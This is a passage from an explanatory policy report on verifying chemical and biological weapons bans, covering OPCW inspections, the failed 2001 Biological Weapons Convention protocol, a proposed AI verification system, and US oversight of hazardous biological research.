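Random choice protects most of the company's secrets while still making fraud risky. Suppose that a plant has 40 filing cabinets and that ten of them contain evidence of forbidden production. If inspectors choose five at random, the chance that they open at least one of the ten is:

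1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 × 26/36) ≈ 78%

If all the evidence is in one cabinet, the chance falls to 5/40, or 12.5%. The method is therefore much better at detecting large-scale cheating than a small, well-hidden project. The guide also warns companies to use managed access sparingly, because covering everything makes inspectors suspicious and the company still has to show that it complies.

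Chemical analysis can expose trade secrets, because a modern instrument can identify almost everything in a sample, including a valuable catalyst. The OPCW's instruments can therefore run in a mode that compares a sample only with a database of chemicals relevant to the Convention. Inspectors learn whether the sample contains a nerve agent or traces of one, but not what else is in it. But they may miss a new agent that isn't in the database.

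Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may ask only for information it needs, must classify sensitive documents and can show them only to staff who need them. If a member state and the OPCW have a dispute over a leak, a special commission can consider it. But the OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff, who have legal immunity.

The U.S. Senate (1997) found this insufficient, so it required the United States to withhold half of its annual contribution to the OPCW if a leak causes an American firm financial loss and the OPCW doesn't waive the responsible employee's immunity. The OPCW does take secrecy seriously. Its annual report refers to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", at that country's request, although it is widely believed to be South Korea. Secrecy also prevents the public from finding out which companies were responsible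 for the 11 issues in 2024.

Chemical companies accepted routine inspections of thousands of private plants that were not suspected of wrongdoing. The American drug industry opposed such inspections when governments tried to negotiate them for biology. The long notice and short visits at most chemical sites do suit the companies, but the industry's involvement could have produced a system too weak to be useful.

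### Search warrants and samples in the United States

The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect (Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Congress then had to reconcile international inspections with the US Constitution, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches.

A 1998 law requires the government to ask a plant's owner for consent before an inspection (U.S. Code's *Sec. 6725* (2012)). If the owner refuses, officials can give a judge an affidavit and an account of how the OPCW selected the site. The judge must "promptly issue" a warrant if the affidavit meets the conditions in U.S. Code's *22 USC 6725*. Officials don't need to suspect the company of anything for a routine inspection, but the Senate required a criminal search warrant, which needs probable cause, for a challenge inspection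 without consent. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law. The original civil fine was up to $25,000 per violation, which is small for a large manufacturer.

Congress also let the president block a challenge inspection and barred the OPCW from sending samples out of the country for analysis. The treaty's supporters objected to both provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001), but Congress kept them.

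The ban on exporting samples protects trade secrets, because an American company cannot easily sue a foreign laboratory that misuses them. But the OPCW normally has at least two designated laboratories analyse a disputed sample separately. By the end of 2024, it had approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries for environmental samples. If only American laboratories can test American samples, a suspicious government has less reason to believe the result. Other countries can also copy the restriction. The president's veto is harder to defend, since the Convention gives an accused country no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

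### The inspection nobody has requested

When one OPCW member demands a challenge inspection of another, the accused country gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, even if the site is undeclared. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority (31 votes). By contrast, an IAEA special inspection normally needs the inspected country's agreement.

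The procedure is slower than the notice period suggests. The accused country can negotiate over the boundary of the site and use managed access inside it. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter:

12 + 108 = 120 hours, or five days after the first notice

Before entering, inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site, and many chemicals leave traces that are hard to remove. Once inside, inspectors have up to 84 hours to carry out the inspection.

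| Question | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What is watched? | Declared plants, their chemicals and their records | Any site that a member names |
| Who checks? | OPCW inspectors, with national officials as escorts | A larger OPCW team |
| Who sees the findings? | The company, its government and OPCW staff who need them | All member states |
| Who can order a stop? | The national government | The accused country's own government, under pressure from other members |
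| What does a breach cost? | Prosecution under national law | Loss of treaty rights, joint sanctions or referral to the United Nations |

In 29 years, no government has requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking the Convention. The Senate instructed the president to seek one urgently if there is persuasive evidence of a violation that threatens national security.

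Governments rarely explain inaction, so the reasons are partly guesswork. One is probably the need to protect intelligence, since a government has to name a site and give grounds for suspecting it, which may reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. The Senate allowed for this by excusing the president from acting when that would endanger intelligence sources. An inspection that found nothing would also help a guilty country claim innocence, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. The long disuse is a further deterrent, because the first request would now look like an exceptionally grave accusation.

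Members also have less confrontational options, such as technical assistance visits. Ukraine requested one from the OPCW in 2024 after an incident at the front, without having to accuse anyone formally or wait for access to enemy territory. Experts collected Ukraine's samples, and two laboratories found CS, a tear gas that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare.

Supporters can argue that challenge inspections deter cheating without being used, and the OPCW holds regular exercises to keep its inspectors ready. Still, a government planning to cheat knows that no country has requested a challenge inspection since 1997, even over Syria.

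### Destroyed stockpiles, Syria and Novichok

The Convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of them. The United States finished last, in July 2023, long after the original deadline. Fourteen countries also declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use (OPCW).

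These figures cover only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 after a nerve-agent attack near Damascus and handed over more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2016, the OPCW confirmed that all the declared weapons had been destroyed. But Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons, and inspectors never managed to verify that the declaration was complete.

The OPCW's questions led Syria to amend its declaration 20 times. The additions included another production plant, four research sites and work on six more chemical agents. By the end of 2024, the inspectors had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. They exposed many omissions but could not force President Bashar al-Assad's government to tell the truth.

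The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successors invited the inspectors in. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Inspectors had worked for a decade without settling the matter, and it took a change of government to do so. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that this work now has less support because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

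Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret, exposed a different weakness. In September 2017, the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared chemical weapons stockpile. The following March, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility.

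No schedule listed Novichok agents at the time, so no routine declaration covered them, but using them as weapons was still illegal under the general purpose criterion. The Senate had anticipated the problem in 1997, when it asked for yearly intelligence reports on new agents outside the schedules. In 2019, members agreed to add several Novichok agents to Schedule 1. A year later, the OPCW found that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related chemical that was still not on any schedule.

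The broad ban therefore still covered the new poison, even though the narrower list used by inspectors was out of date. But the inspectors had no routine way to discover the poison, and a few grams for an assassination would be nearly impossible to find in any case.

### The lapsed American programme for plant security

The Convention mainly covers what governments and companies make. It does much less to stop terrorists from stealing a dangerous chemical or blowing up a tank of chlorine. In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) addressed this danger from 2007. Plants holding more than set amounts of certain chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The department then decided which sites were high-risk, about 3,200 by 2023, and required a security plan for each. Its inspectors checked the plans, and the government checked the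 names of people with access to sensitive areas against its list of suspected terrorists.

Congress had given the programme an expiry date. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to consider the bill failed in the Senate on 26 July 2023, shortly before the summer recess (Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023)). Senator Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress should examine whether such programmes duplicated others. The programme's authority expired on 28 July.

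CISA, the agency that ran CFATS, can no longer inspect plants, enforce their security plans or make them report their chemicals, according to its notice *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) reported that screening for terrorist links also stopped. Companies may keep their fences, guards and cameras, and CISA offers voluntary advice, but officials no longer know which plants have let their security decline.

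An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a programme that may have outlived its usefulness. Paul's question was fair, but Congress let the programme lapse without answering it. No vote was taken against the programme, and the chemical industry's main trade association wanted to keep it. As of December 2026, there is no sign that Congress has restored it. The House bill would have extended it only until July 2025, so Congress would have had to vote on it again by now even if the Senate had passed that bill.

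## The Biological Weapons Convention and the inspections it never got

Inspectors can visit about 5,000 chemical sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no organisation has similar powers to inspect biological sites. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, and 189 states had joined by 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). It has no inspectorate, and its secretariat has about four staff. Its members came closest to agreeing on inspections in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft that most of the negotiating countries supported.

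### What members promised in 1972

The Convention bars members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bars them from making weapons to deliver them. The ban doesn't mention the use of biological weapons, which a 1925 treaty had already prohibited, but members agreed in 1996 that the Convention covers it.

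Like the ban on chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to put it in a bomb. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that the ban therefore covers germs that nobody has discovered yet.

The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States didn't insist on inspections either. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and American officials doubted that such weapons were useful in war or that anyone could verify a ban. A British draft would have let the United Nations investigate complaints, but the final text only lets a member complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Since 1987, members have also exchanged annual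 reports on their laboratories and biodefence work, but many don't file them and nobody checks their accuracy.

### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and broke it almost at once. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made real vaccines and medicines as cover for weapons work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who moved to the United States in 1992, said it came to employ more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and bred antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Other scientists dispute some of Alibek's claims about the most advanced research, but American visitors later saw the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which had ten 20,000-litre fermenters.

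Western governments had a warning in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk. Researchers who went there in the 1990s documented 66 deaths, while *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, a US official's speech published by New Paradigms Forum, says more than 100 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

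The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. According to the same speech, Russia under Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that the programme ever existed.

### Why germs are hard to count

Nuclear inspectors can compare opening and closing stocks because plutonium doesn't grow. Bacteria do. If a single cell divides every half hour, it goes through 40 doublings in 20 hours:

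2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion cells

A government could move one drop of culture from a vaccine laboratory to a secret plant without any inventory showing a loss, then grow more for as long as it supplied nutrients. It could also destroy a stockpile before an inspection and grow another from a frozen vial. Biological agents have no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity.

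The equipment needed to make biological weapons can be small and ordinary. In the late 1990s, a Pentagon team on Project Bacchus used commercial equipment to build a small germ plant in Nevada and produced a harmless relative of anthrax. Civilian and military methods are also largely the same, since vaccine makers use fermenters, centrifuges and freeze-dryers too. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible for this reason.

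These obstacles matter less for a large military programme. An army needs germs in bulk, a way to spread them and somewhere to test them, and much of that has no good civilian explanation. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq tracked the nutrients used to grow bacteria, since they couldn't count the bacteria themselves. Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes, far more than its hospitals could use, and couldn't account for about 17. In July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons. It had disguised its main plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory. The inspectors needed four years to get this far, even with powers that no country would grant voluntarily.

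### What the draft protocol required

In 1991, members of the Convention asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. In 1992 and 1993, the group assessed 21 measures, from satellite images to sampling inside laboratories. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful. Governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

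Each country would have declared its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new international organisation would have picked some of these at random for "transparency visits", giving two weeks' notice and staying for up to two days. The host would have decided how much the visitors could see. Other visits would have dealt with doubtful or missing declarations.

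A member that suspected a violation could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or of a site, declared or not. A site investigation would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's council, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention needs no such approval.

| Question | The Convention today | With the 2001 draft protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What is watched? | Whatever members choose to report | Declared laboratories, plants and biodefence work, and any site under investigation |
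| Who checks? | Nobody routinely | An international inspectorate |
| Who sees the findings? | Other members, and the public if a country publishes its report | The inspected country, with other members seeing the results of investigations |
| Who can order a stop? | The national government, or the Security Council if no permanent member objects | The same |
| What does a breach cost? | Prosecution under national law and possible sanctions | Adds possible loss of rights under the protocol |

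On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft protocol "even with changes". He argued that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing biodefence work and companies' secrets (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) noted that the United States was also rejecting any further attempt to negotiate such an agreement.

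### Whether it would have caught a cheat

Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, and perhaps tens of thousands. Countries would declare only some of these, and inspectors would visit only some of the declared ones. Suppose that a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 200 and receives seven random visits a year. If a secret weapons laboratory is equally likely to be in any of the 10,000, the chance of a visit in a given year is:

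200/10,000 × 7/200 = 0.07%

Mahley added that most visits would go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which were among the least likely to cheat. He argued that chemical weapons were different because their ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so industry makes them in a limited number of recognisable plants.

The calculation is a fair assessment of random visits but not of the whole protocol. Negotiators had chosen which types of site to include in declarations because those sites would be especially useful to a weapons programme. A government that wanted to avoid using declared sites would have to build elsewhere, without the cover of a working laboratory, and an informer or a satellite might then expose it. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, call this a "web of deterrence", in which inspections, export controls, defences and the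 threat of punishment reinforce one another, though they accept that no single part is sufficient. Their argument is reasonable, but it makes the protocol's contribution hard to measure. A government that cheated and still passed a visit could also use the result as evidence of innocence.

Biopreparat offers a partial test. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four of its sites by agreement with Moscow. Their hosts denied everything and kept some areas closed, but the visitors saw enough, including chambers for testing germs in the air, to conclude that Biopreparat was a weapons programme. However, Pasechnik had already told them where to look, so the episode is good evidence for investigations that follow up intelligence but weak evidence for visits chosen at random. In his statement, Mahley concentrated on declarations and routine visits and said much less about investigations.

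### Whether it would have exposed biodefence work

A country that publishes which agents its vaccines and detectors work against also reveals which ones they don't. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme in the talks and therefore the most to lose. He saw no good compromise, because a country could hide violations if the declarations left gaps, and complete declarations would put sensitive information at risk.

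The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because the United States had asked for some of the protection that it now considered inadequate. Mahley acknowledged that the draft already included a number of elements the United States had demanded.

In September 2001, the New York Times revealed Project Bacchus and other secret American work, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a plan to make a modified form of anthrax. Officials said all of it was defensive and therefore legal. It may well have been, but the United States would hardly have accepted the same assurance from Russia or Iran. The disclosure supports Mahley's point that biodefence involves real secrets. It also shows why other countries would want to check, because a bomblet's appearance doesn't reveal whether it was built for defence or attack.

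### Whether it would have exposed drug companies' secrets

The American drug makers' trade association, now known as PhRMA, accepted investigations based on evidence of a violation but opposed routine and random visits. Chemical companies had agreed to routine inspections, but drug companies also worried that inspectors could steal their microbes. A firm may spend years developing a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a visitor who left with a few living cells could grow more. A rumour that a company was under inspection for germ weapons could also hurt its sales. Russian officials had visited Pfizer sites in 1994 under a separate agreement, and the visits seem to have hardened the industry's opposition.

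Mahley argued that even an ordinary tour could give secrets away. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, for example, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. Hiding these details might make an innocent company look guilty.

The draft did a lot to meet these concerns. It let the host control access during random visits, so a company could refuse sampling. Drug companies already admit government inspectors, including foreign ones if they export, although those inspectors check the safety of medicines and do not report to an organisation that includes rival countries.

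In the 1990s, countries including Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Australia, Austria and Brazil took part in trial visits at vaccine plants and other sites. The organisers generally reported that managed access could protect secrets while letting visitors check a declaration. The trials are useful evidence about confidentiality but provide little evidence about detection, because none of the hosts was trying to hide a weapon.

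Protecting secrets also made the visits less useful. Mahley said that transparency visits had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at a guilty site yet could harm innocent ones. Both can be true, since a visitor might learn a plant's capacity without learning whether it had ever made anthrax. But giving the host more control over access weakens the objection that visits expose secrets and strengthens the objection that they miss cheats.

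### The political obstacles

Technical problems don't fully explain the American decision. Pearson and colleagues point out that in July 1998 the United States and 28 other countries reaffirmed their commitment to a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. Biology was not much harder to inspect in 2001 than in 1998, but George W. Bush had replaced Bill Clinton as president. Mahley maintained that American objections went back to 1995. Pearson and colleagues reply that the United States submitted only about 16 of more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. That suggests limited enthusiasm, though a country can object without submitting papers.

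Mahley also doubted that the Senate would approve the text. Countries disagreed about trade as well. Some wanted groups of exporters to stop restricting sales of biological equipment once the protocol took effect, and one delegation wanted to delete the references to commercial secrets. Washington regarded export controls as one of its better tools against proliferation, and it was being asked to give them up for a protocol it didn't trust.

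Some Americans disagreed, including the former ambassador James Leonard. At a House hearing on 10 July, reported with Mahley's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), he argued that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final deal. They could have gone ahead without the United States, but chose not to. Some governments may also have found it easier to support the text because they expected the United States to block it. In late 2001 the United States proposed voluntary national measures instead, which *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC* describes as "mostly old ideas".

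### The working group and the promised AI system

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the remaining text covers some of the hardest disputes, and nothing is binding until every member accepts the whole report. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States objected to several passages in August.

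If the report succeeds, it would set up bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, plus another working group to discuss compliance and verification, but it would not create inspections. In February the United States wanted that group to consider only the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Other countries wanted it to consider more of the treaty, including, for some, the promises of technical cooperation. Delegates also disagreed about whether to mention "legally-binding" measures, as they had at the 2022 review conference.

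The working group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to agree that week (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). The group's report would then go to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

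President Trump seemed to reverse American policy on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found no published plan or working paper for it.

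American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva that December (UNODA, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats*, 2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. CBW Events' daily reports on the February and August 2026 sessions record no American proposal for an AI verification system.

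AI software that compared purchases, publications and satellite images could still help, and might have detected Iraq's 40 tonnes of growth medium much sooner. But governments would have to trust the data and whoever ran the software, and the American speakers avoided questions about this. A building the software flagged might also be a vaccine plant, and the present Convention gives nobody the right to go in and check.

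## Oversight of hazardous biological research in the United States

The treaty banning biological weapons provides no inspectors, so each country has to oversee its own laboratories. American oversight of hazardous biology began in 1974, when scientists paused some of their own experiments. It now combines funding conditions, a list of dangerous germs, and restrictions on particular experiments, and the government rewrote much of it in 2026.

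### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues warned that the altered bacteria might infect people, and he dropped the plan. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. No law backed the request, but researchers seem to have respected it.

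About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and a few would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these principles into its Guidelines in 1976. The scientists had written the first version of the rules, as AI companies later did with their safety frameworks, but once NIH adopted the rules, a researcher could no longer relax them unilaterally.

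An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA work must apply the Guidelines to all such work, whoever funds it. It must also keep a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution, to review experiments locally. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the current and proposed rules, institutions have 30 days to report significant accidents and violations, and must report some exposures immediately. The ultimate penalty is the loss of grants. Committee members know the building and the people in it, which helps them spot problems, but most of them are also judging colleagues.

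NIH relaxed the Guidelines several times as the feared accidents did not happen. A funding agency could do this much more easily than Congress could have amended a law.

### Private laboratories and the Reedley case

The Guidelines don't apply to a company that takes no NIH money. In the late 1970s, Congress considered bills to cover private laboratories but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on everyone within its limits, including companies, in 1977.

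The Guidelines also focus on modified genes, so work with natural tuberculosis bacteria can fall outside them. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover natural germs that cause human disease, as well as toxins and modified organisms. The replacement would still apply only to institutions with NIH funding. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet finalized the policy.

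In December 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside, she found an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold pregnancy and Covid-19 tests. Officials later found nearly 1,000 mice and many containers of biological material, some labelled as HIV, malaria or tuberculosis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) examined the labels but, according to a House committee, declined to test the samples. Local officials then destroyed the samples, so nobody can now be sure what they contained.

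Officials discovered the laboratory after noticing a hose. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran it with offences concerning the tests, but not with possessing the pathogens. No general federal law required a private laboratory to have a licence for the pathogens named on most of those labels. The company had no federal grant to lose, and no biosafety committee oversaw it.

### The Select Agent Program

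Separate laws do bind private laboratories, but only those that have particular germs or toxins. After an Ohio man ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995, Congress responded by regulating transfers of the most dangerous agents. In 2001, mailed letters containing anthrax killed five people. Two laws passed in 2002 extended the controls to possession of these agents and require officials to report thefts, losses and releases to Congress each year, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) explains.

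CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory must register before it acquires a listed agent, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors examine security, safety equipment and records. If they find a serious problem, they can suspend work with one agent, by one researcher or in one room, according to the programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. For lesser but repeated failures, they can require a plan with deadlines and progress reports. Possessing a listed agent without registering can bring up to five years in prison.

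The newest annual report is for 2024, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded:

| Item | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| People with active security clearances | 8,902 |
| People refused access | 18 |
| Reports of a release | 273 |
| Reports of a loss | 9 |
| Reports of a theft | 0 |
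| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

That is almost as many inspections as the chemical weapons inspectors carried out that year, for 230 institutions instead of about 5,000 sites.

In the 273 reports, a "release" can mean only that a worker may have been exposed inside the laboratory. None of the reported incidents led to illness or to spread outside. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the institution recovered the material in the other. This broad duty to report produced a little over one report per institution in a year, few enough for officials to read and sort. California's reporting duty for AI developers is much narrower.

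Researchers complain about the cost of the 2002 rules. In a 2010 paper, Dias and colleagues compared publications from before and after the rules and found that research on anthrax and Ebola had grown, but that each published paper cost two to five times as much in federal grants. Some of the increase in cost probably came from the surge of funding after the anthrax letters, since new laboratories take time to produce results.

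A list can also cover germs that don't need such tight control. Three species of Brucella, which infect livestock and sometimes people, were among the agents most often registered with CDC in 2024. Officials took them off the list in early 2025, after scientists had argued for years that the rules hindered work on a disease that occurs naturally in American wildlife. Some laboratories may no longer need to register as a result.

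Hospitals and researchers also sometimes discover a listed agent that they didn't know they had. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting for Discovered Select Agents and Toxins* cites a federal notice's count of at least 100 such discoveries at unregistered sites since 2003. Officials proposed a specific duty to report these discoveries (Federal Register, 2024).

### The ferret experiments

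The Select Agent Program mainly controls who can possess dangerous pathogens. In late 2011, a dispute began over which experiments scientists should be allowed to perform on them. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, set out to learn whether the virus could become more transmissible between people.

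Fouchier's team altered the H5N1 flu virus and passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until it spread through the air between cages. Kawaoka put an altered H5N1 surface protein on a human flu virus, with a similar result. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air survived, but the experiments suggested that a handful of mutations might be enough for H5N1 to start a pandemic. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a germ a new or stronger ability.

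In December 2011, a federal advisory board asked the journals to leave key details out of the two papers. Flu researchers paused similar experiments the next month, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full. The viruses already existed by the time officials considered the danger, so officials could control only the publication.

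Supporters argued that the mutations would help health officials to recognise a dangerous strain in birds. Critics answered that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic that the work was meant to prevent. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby put numbers on this. From recorded infections in American high-containment laboratories, they estimated a 0.2% chance that a worker would become infected in a year of work in one laboratory. They put the chance that such an infection would spread worldwide at 5% to 60%:

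0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

One estimate put each laboratory's chance of starting a pandemic in any year at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Fouchier replied that his vaccinated staff and specially built laboratory made the danger far smaller, and estimated about one pandemic in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, and both depend on assumptions that nobody can test safely. Nuclear inspectors can measure material in kilograms, but regulators deciding whether a biological experiment is worth the risk have no equivalent measure.

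### Four policies in fourteen years

In 2012, the government began to require reviews of seven types of experiment with 15 listed agents. A 2014 policy put universities in charge of identifying this work. In October 2014, after safety lapses at the CDC involving anthrax and H5N1, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review. NIH staff were to refer projects that they "reasonably anticipated" would create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. By early 2023, the department had reviewed only three projects. That may be because such work is rare, but Congress's auditors found that the department had not clearly defined "reasonably anticipated." The department reviewed only projects that NIH referred,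 so NIH was deciding whether its own projects needed outside scrutiny.

A policy issued in May 2024 covered many more agents and made universities screen projects for them. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that it "vastly expands" the research that needs review and places substantial new burdens on scientists and administrators. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for replacing it within 120 days and suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

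The suspension affected much more than research on pandemic viruses. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were on hold in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, a disease that usually spreads slowly and responds to treatment. In July 2026, NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the paused work would stay paused.

### The ban of July 2026

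The replacement came more than 14 months after the order. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dropped the list of germs and bans federal money for research with any biological agent that seeks or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of natural molecules
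2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". A scientist whose work might fit this description must halt it or submit it for review. A university committee prepares a risk assessment, and a new independent federal board then has 90 days, where practicable, to advise the agency that would fund the work. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. A violation can lead to the immediate loss of grants for the scientist or the whole university, and to a ban on new life sciences funding for up to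 five years.

Fouchier's experiment would clearly be banned, because its aim was to make H5N1 transmissible. A harder case is an experiment that makes a tuberculosis bacterium resistant to a drug to learn how the drug fails. It fits the third outcome, but scientists could disagree about whether it threatens society. Under the policy, the benefits for new medicines "should be weighed" against the harm, but the policy doesn't specify how much benefit is enough.

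Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter control, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought it was meant to scare people away from all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Good training would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from deliberately copying the published results.

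*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences. This avoids relying on an outdated list, but scientists can no longer look up whether a rule applies to them. Agencies are supposed to explain the details in guidance, but the policy gives them 120 days to do so in one passage and 180 in another. The earlier deadline passed in mid-November, and no agency appears to have published any guidance.

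### Screening orders for DNA

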